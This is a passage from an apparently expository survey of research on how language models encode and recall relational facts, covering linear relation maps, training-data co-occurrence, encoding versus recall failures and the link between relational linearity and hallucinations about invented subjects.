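If the vector for France is (2, 1), the map gives (4, 1), which is the model's vector for writing "Paris". Japan, at (1, 3), goes to (5, 5), for "Tokyo". Many formulas would fit two pairs, so the map has to be tested on a country that wasn't used to choose its numbers. Italy, at (2, 2), goes to (5, 3). If the model's vector for "Rome" is there too, the map generalizes. Another relation applies a different map to the same subject. With *o*₁ = 2*s*₁ and *o*₂ = *s*₁ − *s*₂ + 3, France goes to (4, 4), which could be the vector for "French".

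To get *W*, the researchers took eight examples of a relation, measured how small changes in *s* changed *o* inside the model, and averaged the results. They did not train *W* to give correct answers, which matters because a trained classifier can learn a relation that the model itself never uses.

They then tested each map in two ways. **Faithfulness** is how often the map gives the same first token as the full model for new subjects. **Causality** is how often they can use the map to change the model's answer. For example, they used a map to work out how to alter the vector for Miles Davis so that GPT-J would say he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

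For 48% of the 47 relations, a linear map reproduced GPT-J's answers for most subjects. The two measures were also correlated across relations (0.84), so the maps describe something that GPT-J uses. But some relations had no good map. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method matched more than 6% of those answers. How well a single linear map works for a relation is called relational linearity, and it is also related to whether models guess or decline to answer.

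The maps can also reveal a fact that the model fails to state. Hernandez and colleagues wrote "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice and had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J ranked the true answer first on only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. When the researchers applied the relation's map to the model's internal state, the true answer came first on 54%. They chose facts that GPT-J gets right without the repeated false sentence, so these errors do not come from a failure to learn the relation.

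### How often the model has met the fact

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found one reason why only some relations have good maps. They counted how often the subjects and objects of about two dozen relations appeared together in the training text of three open models. These counts had a correlation of 0.82 with causality. Maps worked almost perfectly once the average pair in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo 1B. The stage of training made little difference. Very common relations already had good maps after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the total for OLMo 7B.

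This result makes it hard to treat co-occurrence and relations as competing explanations. As with Kang and Choi's document counts, a high co-occurrence count also means the model has probably seen the fact itself more often. After enough examples, the models had a map for the whole relation, which a record of word co-occurrences would not contain.

Models can also state facts without such a map. Given a few solved examples, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. On average, a star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times in the training text. Perhaps the model stores such facts one by one, or uses a method that a linear formula cannot capture.

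The pattern persists in newer models. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) measured faithfulness for 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B. The table gives some of the results.

| Relation | Map matches the model's answer | Average number of subjects per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 95% | 64 |
| Landmark's continent | 92% | 189 |
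| Country's capital | 88% | 1 |
| Product's maker | 68% | 17 |
| Company's headquarters | 54% | 4 |
| Country's currency | 40% | 1.3 |
| Person's father | 7% | 1 |
| Company's chief executive | 5% | 1 |

High scores are easier to get when there are few possible answers, as with continents. Scoring only the first token can also inflate the scores. When asked where people studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map that also predicts "University" as the first token counts as a match. Neither problem explains the score for capitals, although that score comes from fewer than ten test countries. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a different test and found that relational linearity also varies between models and with the wording of the question.

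In OLMo 3, the correlation between co-occurrence and faithfulness was only 0.46, though the measures differ from those of Merullo and colleagues. Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor. They measured how highly the answer ranks among the words a model is ready to produce after a neutral prompt that names no relation, such as "France is known for". The higher the answer ranked, the better the relation's map tended to work, with a correlation of 0.74 in OLMo 3 and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models of up to 27 billion parameters. On this account, the vector for France already contains Paris, but a person's vector rarely contains their father's name.

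### Capitals and largest cities

That explanation raises the original worry again, because the word that comes up most readily for a subject may be the one that appears with it most often. To check this, Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo 3 for the capital and the largest city of 31 countries where the two differ. A learner that relied only on co-occurrence would give the same city for both. The model did so for nine countries, including the Philippines and Burundi. For the other 22, including Canada and Australia, it named both cities correctly.

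The researchers then swapped terms between the maps for those 22 countries. In the formula, *Ws* depends on the country and *b* does not. They combined the *b* for capitals with the *Ws* for largest cities, and the hybrid named 12 capitals, as many as the original map. On its own, *b* named none. So *b* seems to specify which relation the question is about, while *Ws* supplies the model's information about the country. The opposite hybrid named only eight largest cities, compared with 12 for the original map.

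Even the original maps were wrong about ten countries that the full model got right. Some of their wrong answers were famous cities associated with the country, such as Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland. The learning claim predicts errors like these, but the full model didn't make them, so the rest of its processing must have avoided them.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division of labour in models trained on artificial facts. The subject's vector held all the facts about that subject, and a later part of the network selected the one needed to answer the question. The researchers then replaced every fact with a new random one, wrote the new facts into the subject vectors, and left the later part unchanged. The later part still selected the right answers with substantial accuracy, so it had learned how to use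 a relation and had not just memorised particular pairs.

### What word statistics can explain

Reading information out of a model is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran well-known experiments in which researchers had predicted the locations of places from a language model's internal state, but used static word embeddings instead. These give each word a single fixed vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. They explained 50% to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world. Language models did considerably better, but much of their lead came from identifying which place a name refers to. With a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article instead of each word, the results matched those of Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

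This is probably because texts about neighbouring places use many of the same words for languages, customs and weather. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains mathematically how such patterns of word use can produce orderly layouts in both word embeddings and transformers.

These findings do not overturn the results on relation maps. Barenholtz leaves out causal evidence, such as the experiments in which Hernandez and colleagues changed a model's answers by altering its vectors. But the findings make it harder to distinguish learning relations from learning which words appear together, and the claim that models learn relations depends on that distinction. Although a single count of how often two words appear together reveals little about how the things they name are related, counts over many thousands of words contain much more, including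 a rough map of the world.

### An unnamed city

If no training document states a relation, a model cannot state it by repeating a sentence it has read. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave Paris the name "City 50337" and finetuned GPT-3.5 on its distances from other cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. They did the same with Tokyo, New York, São Paulo and Lagos, using about 5,000 examples for each city, none of which identified the city on its own.

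The training text gave distances from City 50337 only to known cities at least 2,000 km away, so City 50337 never appeared with Paris, the city it stood for, or with London. Co-occurrence would therefore give a model no reason to choose Paris. Yet when asked directly, the finetuned models named the correct city 56% of the time on average. They also gave an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. To do this, a model has to combine many distances with what it already knows about geography.

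GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the same task when given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and tested without reasoning before it answered. This is the opposite of the reversal curse, where models did well with facts in the prompt and badly with facts from training.

Other tasks had mixed results:

- **Functions:** After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, models could often write down a simple rule such as *x* + 14, but they had trouble with rules that both multiply and add. They could also work out an input from an output, although they had seen only the other order. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse did not apply because the models already knew how to invert such functions.
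- **Coins:** Models trained on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time gave that figure a higher probability than models trained on a 70% coin did. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' direct answers were still often wrong.
- **Mixed functions:** When two unnamed functions produced the training examples, models did better than the baseline at identifying the pair but still performed poorly.

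GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. But each hidden fact had its own large, narrow set of examples. In ordinary training text, the clues to an unstated relation are scattered among unrelated material, and this experiment does not show how often models infer the relation from them.

### Categories that nobody names

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary training. They continued pretraining models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on text in which facts about eight invented things made up only 2% to 4% of the tokens. The things belonged to a tree of categories, much as robins and sparrows are birds, and birds are animals. The text never mentioned the categories, so a model could learn them only from the properties the things shared.

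The researchers then stated a new property for one thing and checked whether the model extended it to others. For another thing in the same category, the model gave the new property a higher probability than properties from other categories. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. They could also reconstruct the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B's vectors.

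The same ability can produce hallucinations. No sentence stated that the second thing had the new property, so the model guessed from similarity. This works well when a model applies what it has learned about robins to sparrows. But a model that has learned that many comic actors are British may wrongly conclude that Harry Shearer is too, in which case it has learned how things are grouped and drawn a false conclusion from the grouping.

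The effect was stronger in models that had more ordinary pretraining before they saw the invented facts, but weaker in larger models trained on the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models can memorise the individual facts quickly and so need categories less. The effect also faded after the researchers stopped including the facts in training, so a model can lose a relation that its training text no longer supports.

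### Links that become a map

The star-shaped networks of Noroozizadeh and colleagues allow a more exact comparison between stored pairs and learned structure. Let Φ(*u*) be the vector for a point *u*. A model could score a possible neighbour *v* in either of two ways:

Lookup table: score = Φ(*u*)ᵀ *W* Φ(*v*)
Geometric memory: score = Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*)

A geometric memory does not use *W*, the record of which points were neighbours. Suppose the first point on a chain has the vector (1.0, 0.2), the last point on that chain has (0.9, 0.1), and the last point on another chain has (0.1, 1.0). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.92 for the first point and the last point on its own chain, and 0.30 for the first point and the last point on the other chain, so the model can find the right chain with one comparison.

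Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested networks with as many as 50,000 points. On some of them, models that had trained only on the individual links and the first steps of 75% of the routes chose the correct first step on every unseen route. The geometry also appeared when models trained on links alone, so practice in finding routes did not cause it.

The models learned the geometry even though a lookup table was easier to learn. On small networks, a lookup table formed after two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vectors, the same designs could fit the data with a lookup table, so a lack of capacity did not force the models to learn the geometry. In a simpler network, they trace the effect to training favouring broad patterns of connection, but they do not have a full explanation for transformers.

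### From co-occurrence to something else

The experiment on speech to children in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* shows a similar change during training. Every noun has two unrelated tokens, one for the scene and one for speech, and the model has to learn that they go together.

For each of 100 nouns, the researchers measured how much the matching object in the scene helps the model predict the spoken word:

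gain = average of log [ *p*(word | matching object) / *p*(word | different object) ]

If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.20 when there is a book in the scene and 0.02 when there is a toy, the gain is log 10, or about 2.3. The researchers also counted how many 512-token stretches of training text contained both tokens for a noun. At regular points in training, they fitted a straight line that predicts each noun's gain from the logarithm of its count. *R*² is the share of the variation in gain between nouns that co-occurrence explains.

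In transformers, *R*² rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the average gain kept growing. In an LSTM, an older type of network, *R*² kept rising but the gain stayed small. The fall in *R*² suggests that the transformers had stopped relying on co-occurrence, but does not prove it. If common words improve first and rarer words catch up, frequency will explain less of the difference between them even if the model still relies on co-occurrence.

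The researchers found better evidence inside the network. Some attention heads, small units that copy information from one position to another, linked the object in the scene to the point where the model predicts the word. Switching these heads off late in training raised the average error on the spoken word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. The transformers therefore had a specific mechanism for looking up the object in the scene.

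### Why a learned relation may work in only one direction

The claim that models fail to learn the relations in their training text is too general. Models learn many relations in a form that applies to new subjects, and they can infer some that no document states. But they learn common relations better than rare ones, and what they learn depends on the stage of training and on the rest of the data.

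Relation maps are consistent with Wang and Sun's account of the reversal curse and Shi's account of failures to combine facts. The map for capitals takes a vector for France as a subject and produces a vector for writing "Paris", but the model may use a different vector to look up facts about Paris. Hernandez and colleagues calculated an approximate inverse of *W* to edit the model's answers, but a model trained on the forward direction does not learn from that training to calculate the inverse.

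Models also learn to combine relations much later in pretraining than they learn single relations. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) reported a test in which the prompt gave three people's birth years and stated which other people were born in the same years. The model had to immediately name the birth year of one of those other people, with three years to choose from. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing. Merullo and colleagues found good maps for common relations in a slightly smaller model after it had trained on less than a twentieth as many tokens.

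## Is a fact missing or hard to recall?

According to the causal claim, models hallucinate because they failed to encode facts. Some earlier results suggested instead that models had encoded the facts but could not recall them. For example, models that chose the wrong scientist could often answer separate questions about the deciding fact. But those questions had only two options, and they did not show how common each kind of failure is.

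Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured failures of encoding ("empty shelves") and failures of recall ("lost keys") in 13 models. An ordinary accuracy score counts both as the same error.

### One success or four

Outside researchers cannot inspect the weights of models such as GPT-5, so the test relies only on what a model writes. Each fact comes from a Wikipedia passage and links a subject to an object that appears later in the passage. For example, in the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, Oasis is the subject and the Boardwalk is the object.

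To test encoding, the researchers recreate the conditions in which the model probably encountered the fact. They give it the passage up to where "the Boardwalk" would appear and let it continue. A chatbot might continue in some other reasonable way, so in a second task they replace the last sentence with a question about the club. They turn thinking off for both tasks because it could let a model work out the answer from other facts.

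Four questions, asked without the passage, test the model's knowledge. Two direct questions ask where Oasis played their first gig, one in Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday wording. Two reverse questions ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

A model answers each question eight times, and its grade is

*g* = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A grade above 0.5 is a pass. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it knows the fact only if it passes all four questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model completes the passage correctly six times out of eight. It also passes both direct questions, but names Oasis in only three of eight answers to a reverse question. Its grade on that question is 0.375, so it encodes the fact but does not know it. The researchers repeat the four questions with thinking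 on, which gives five possible profiles for the Oasis fact:

| Profile | Passes with the Oasis passage | Passes all four questions without thinking | Passes all four with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

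In the last profile, the model may have worked out the club from other facts it learned about Oasis, or guessed correctly. A sixth combination, in which a model fails with the passage but passes all four questions without thinking, was very rare, so the researchers left it out.

### What the models had stored

The benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the six above and a multiple-choice version of the last four. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out facts from the opening text of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and write the questions. They discarded a fact if a web search suggested that any of its questions had more than one answer. The 13 models, all from Google and OpenAI, gave more than four million answers. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of the models. Inference without encoding accounts for 1% or less in each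 row.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

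GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without it.

Most of these failures were also hallucinations. In fewer than 5% of cases, the model declined to answer, was only partly right or gave an answer that could not be graded, so a model that could not recall a fact usually stated something false.

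In the Gemma models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as size increased from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger models had stored many more facts, but they had trouble recalling a good part of the additional ones.

Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring rules. Suppose a model passes each task 93% of the time, independently of the others. It passes at least one of two encoding tasks 99.5% of the time, but all four questions only 75% of the time. It would seem to have a recall problem even though it found every task equally hard. Calderon and colleagues chose the strict rule because they held that knowing a fact should not depend on how somebody asks. The rule does not explain the whole gap, though. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded.

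### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of pages with those from the least viewed fifth. GPT-5 encoded 98% of the popular facts and 91% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 78% of the popular ones but only 53% of the rare ones. The gap in recall was more than three times the gap in encoding, although researchers have usually attributed poor performance on rare facts to models failing to encode them. Page views are an imperfect measure of how often a fact appears in training text, and Calderon and colleagues expect a better measure to show an even stronger pattern.

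The results also show that the reversal curse persists in large models. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. This gap is far smaller than GPT-4's when it was asked to name celebrities' parents and then those parents' children.

The disadvantage on reverse questions mostly disappeared when the questions were multiple choice. GPT-5 scored 91% on reverse questions and 86% on direct ones. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did worse by 0.3 to 6.5 points. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

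The multiple-choice results are good evidence that the fact is in the model's weights, but not that the model has a link from the Boardwalk back to Oasis. When "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from each band on the list and check where that band first played, which requires only the direction it learned in training.

Thinking may help with reverse questions because it lets a model use the same method, writing down a few Manchester bands and checking each one. Thinking raised GPT-5's score on reverse questions by 19 points, compared with 12 for direct questions, and cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

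### Could the models have memorised only the wording?

Completing a Wikipedia passage may show only that a model remembers a string of words. A person can recite a poem in a foreign language without understanding it, and according to the learning claim, models similarly reproduce their training text without having learned the relations it describes.

Calderon and colleagues accept part of this. They define encoding through memorisation, and take a completed passage as enough evidence that the model has stored a fact but not that it knows the fact, so they test knowledge separately. In their second encoding task, the model must also answer a question that is not in the original passage, though the prompt still includes the rest of the passage.

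The objection has little force for the facts that a model recalled directly (between 62% and 72% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), because the model answered without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For the rest, the best evidence is the effect of thinking. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. So completing the passage predicts whether a model can eventually use the fact. But a thinking model might recite the passage to itself and find the answer there, which would require only a memory of the wording.

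Like the tests with invented countries, WikiProfile has no questions where the relation and a misleading word pattern lead to different answers. A model that had learned only a strong co-occurrence between Oasis and the Boardwalk could therefore pass all four questions. The study can show that the weights contain something about the fact, but we need other experiments, such as those on capitals and largest cities, to find out whether that includes the relation.

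Another objection is that Wikipedia facts are the easiest for a model to store. Developers value Wikipedia as training text, other websites copy it, and the tested facts come from the opening paragraphs of its articles. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly so that even small models would have encoded some facts to test. They acknowledge that it covers relatively prominent facts and that their findings may not hold elsewhere. The figure of 95% to 98% therefore does not apply to facts such as the staff of a small company or the details of an obscure court case, where the main problem could still be that models have not stored the facts.

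### Answers inside the model

Researchers have found a similar gap by inspecting models' internal states. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. They had models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question 30 times, then used the probe to choose one of the answers. This helped most when a model had no preference for the right answer. On questions where one Mistral model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but was occasionally right, using the probe raised accuracy by tens of percentage points.

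The probes worked poorly on tasks unlike those they were trained on. A probe trained on factual questions did little better on unrelated tasks than a simple measure based on the model's output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of truth, each tied to a skill. This complicates Mácha's argument that nothing inside a model represents truth, because these signals do track it, though only within a limited range of questions.

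Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea a precise definition. They collected up to 1,000 different answers to a question and scored each one, then calculated

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

They calculated *K* with scores based on the model's output probabilities and again with scores from a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher *K* than every score based on its outputs.

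In one example, the researchers asked a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. It ranked "Volvo" above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so *K* was 3/8. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true and ranked the answers by its probability of replying "True", *K* rose to 5/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so its *K* was 1.

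The causal claim predicts this kind of error, in which a familiar association between "B58" and BMW displaces the correct answer. But the model also had information that pointed to Volvo. The error seems to have occurred when the model wrote its answer, after it had learned the relation.

Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best score from the outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for a Llama model. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

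A probe can learn things that the model itself never uses, so these figures are less direct evidence than the answers in WikiProfile. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probes on separate questions to keep them from memorising the test facts. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge and recall failure may be the same thing, and that the right prompt might get a model to state a fact that seems detectable only in its internal states.

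### Changing the prompt but not the question

Conversely, a slightly different prompt can make a model get a fact wrong that it has just stated correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) picked questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then put irrelevant text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases in which the model now answered wrongly. They measured how certain the model was, for example by the probability of the first token in its answer.

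Between 10% and 40% of these hallucinations had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These confident errors overlapped far more than chance would predict between the child's request and a different prompt, about two students taking a test, so they were not random slips. The student prompt is the weaker test because, unlike the child's request, it mentions that most students get some questions wrong, which may invite mistakes.

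In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sort errors by whether changing the prompt can fix them. They ask a model the same question in up to 30 equivalent wordings, with different instructions and different settings for picking tokens, without adding information. They call an error a semantic illusion if any version gets the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt. In their tests, existing methods for reducing hallucinations corrected semantic illusions far more often than confabulations.

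With so many attempts, a lucky guess can cause a confabulation to be misclassified as a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues also point out that no test of this kind can distinguish a fact that is absent from one that nobody has found the right prompt for. More prompts can only move errors out of the confabulation group, so the size of that group is an upper limit on how many facts the model cannot access. WikiProfile supplies the original passage, which is a much stronger prompt and may find facts that 30 rewordings would miss.

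The two studies seem to disagree about wording. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between questions in Wikipedia's wording and in everyday wording, and found no significant difference. But they compared success rates over the whole benchmark, so a model could still recall some facts only with Wikipedia's wording and others only with everyday wording, as long as there were about as many of each.

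### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Thinking helps with two-step questions for a clear reason, but it is less obvious why it should help a model remember where Oasis first played. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think became more consistent. They therefore rule out the explanation that thinking helps these models by making their answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent. The benefit may therefore depend on training and not just on the extra text.

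In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested why thinking helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. They replaced its thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation for each token. Too much filler lowered accuracy, and no amount of it matched real thinking.

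The content of the thinking matters too. The model mostly listed candidate answers and recalled related facts, and seldom reasoned in steps. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of thinking, measured by whether at least one of many attempts was right. Related facts seem to help in the same way as the Wikipedia passage in the encoding test, except that the model has to write them itself.

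A model may make false claims in its thinking. Gekhman and colleagues checked these claims with a web search and found that the final answer was more likely to be false when the thinking contained false claims. Choosing answers whose thinking contained only true claims improved accuracy.

Models also do not fully use this ability by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models that already think before answering and found that telling them to think step by step still improved their recall. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, improved it further.

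### Facts tied to their context

For well-known facts and the leading models of 2025, these results are strong evidence against the claim that models hallucinate because they fail to learn the relations in their training text. GPT-5 had failed to encode 4% of the facts, while it had encoded another 34% but could not recall them without thinking. If most false answers concern facts that a model has stored, a failure to store facts cannot be the main cause of those answers.

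The hypothesis could be revised to fit the evidence. In this version, models learn facts but tie each one to its context in training, which includes the surrounding passage, the order of the names and the kind of text. A model hallucinates when a question provides too little of that context for it to recall the fact, and it produces something more familiar instead. This explains why providing the passage helps, why reverse questions are harder and why related facts improve recall. It also fits the finetuning experiments in which models stored a fact but could not use it as a step towards another. The original hypothesis explains the difficulty of reverse questions less well, since co-occurrence has no direction.

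Calderon and colleagues did not control what their models were trained on, so they could only infer how training contexts affect recall. Popular facts appear in more kinds of text than rare ones, but they also appear more often, and either could make them easier to recall. Researchers could separate the two effects by training one model on a hundred copies of a passage containing a fact, and another on a hundred different passages containing the same fact. If the recast hypothesis is right, both models should be able to complete the passages they were trained on, but the second should be much better at answering questions about the fact when no passage is given.

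## Why do models answer when they do not know?

A model that lacks a fact, or cannot recall it, could say "I don't know", but in the WikiProfile tests, models seldom did so when they failed to recall a fact. A missing fact leads to a hallucination only if the model answers anyway, and the causal claim does not explain why it would. Researchers have proposed three explanations, based on how models represent relations, how they recognise names and how developers score tests.

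### Questions about things that do not exist

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented people, companies, stars and products. Their test set, SyntHal, covers 15 relations with 200 invented subjects each. For example, they asked which constellation the star Bolo-03459 belongs to and who runs Dalete Systems. The training text should contain no answers to these questions, so models should decline to answer, and the researchers counted every specific answer as a hallucination. They searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for all 3,000 subjects and found possible matches for only five, all superheroes.

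The four main models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were instructed to answer in a single short phrase. Llama 3.1 gave a specific answer to 21% of the questions and Qwen2.5 to 87%. The rates also differed between relations, and Lu and colleagues suspected relational linearity was the reason.

In the toy corpus, the learner of relations had a blank where a fact was missing, but a linear map gives an output for every input. If a model uses one linear map to get from any star to its constellation, the map also returns something for a star that does not exist, and the result will probably resemble a constellation. For a relation with no such map, the model has to rely on what it has stored about the particular subject. If it has stored nothing, it may be more likely to decline.

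### The linearity score

To measure linearity, the researchers took real examples of each relation, fitted a linear map to three quarters of them and tested it on the rest. If *s* is the vector for a subject, *o* the vector for its object and *ô* the map's prediction of *o*, the score is

Δcos = average of [cos(*ô*, *o*) − cos(*s*, *o*)]

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score measures how much closer in direction the map brings the subject's vector to the object's. If *s* is (1, 0) and *o* is (3, 4), their cosine is 0.6. If the map predicts (4, 3), the cosine of the prediction and *o* is 0.96, and this example contributes the difference, 0.36, to the average.

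Unlike Hernandez and colleagues, Lu and colleagues fitted their maps to examples, so these maps could capture patterns that the model does not use. However, the scores correlate strongly (0.86 to 0.90) with how often a map of this kind predicts the first token of the model's own answer.

### More linear relations, more false answers

The table shows how often each model answered questions about invented subjects under three instructions. The correlation is between a relation's linearity and its hallucination rate when the model had to answer in a short phrase.

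| Model | Short phrase | Correlation with linearity | No instruction | "Answer only if you know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 0.66 | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.58 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 0.84 | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% | 0.60 | 27.2% | 0.0% |

In all four models, hallucinations were more common for more linear relations. The first version of Lu and colleagues' study, from January 2026, covered only six relations and reported correlations of 0.78 to 0.82. Fifteen relations is still a small number, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemma's correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.95. The pattern also appeared in larger models, with a correlation of 0.90 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 for one with 123 billion. The 123-billion-parameter model still answered 68% of the questions.

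In the researchers' examples, the relation between a star and its constellation has a linearity score of 0.92, and the relation between a company and its chief executive has a score of 0.62. When asked for the constellation of the star Bolo-03459, a model answered Scorpius, which is a real constellation. When asked for the chief executive of Dalete Systems, a fictitious company, a model named Golan Vekstein, who also appears to be fictitious. So a model does not always decline to answer when a relation is less linear, and it sometimes names someone or something that does not exist.

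Lu and colleagues found a similar difference in errors about real subjects. They collected 13,960 answers that did not match the recorded fact and checked whether each was the right kind of thing, such as a country for a question about countries. About 81% were, and the share rose with linearity in every model (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). One model named Nike as the developer of the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting. This error may have come from a word association and a learned relation together. It looks like the kind of error that the causal claim predicts, because "shoe" and "Nike" often appear together, but the model also named a company, as the relation requires.

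### Can learning a relation cause hallucinations?

When the models chose to answer questions about real subjects, they were also right more often for more linear relations. This held in all four models, across 28 relations. Lu and colleagues suggest that linear structure helps a model answer correctly when it has learned a fact, but leads it to answer wrongly when it has not. If they are right, some hallucinations happen because a model has learned a relation well, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that models hallucinate because they fail to learn relations.

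The evidence for this mechanism is only correlational, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. They calculated the maps from real subjects and did not check whether a map predicts the answers that models gave about invented ones. The evidence would be much stronger if the map for constellations turned the vector for Bolo-03459 into the vector for Scorpius. It would be stronger still if changing the part of the vector that the map uses made the model name another constellation.

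The most serious alternative explanation for the link between linearity and hallucination is the number of possible answers. There are only seven continents but a vast number of possible fathers, so a continent is easier to guess and may also be easier for a linear map to predict. A map that ignored the star and always returned a typical constellation could score highly if the vectors for constellations are similar. When the researchers controlled for the effective number of different answers in their data, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). It remained significant with five other controls of this type, including the share of the most common answer.

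Another possibility is that developers train chatbots to decline personal questions, such as who somebody's father is, and that these questions happen to involve relations that are less linear. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the correlation was stronger in the base version of Llama (0.81) than in the chat version (0.58). The base version has not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

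In the last column of the table, the instruction to answer only with knowledge, and otherwise to reply "I don't know", nearly eliminated the hallucinations. The weights were the same under all three instructions, so the models had learned the same relations in each case, and whether they hallucinated depended on how they interpreted the user's request. But all the subjects in this test were invented, so the result does not show whether the cautious instruction would also have led the models to decline questions they could have answered.

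### A refusal that familiar names switch off

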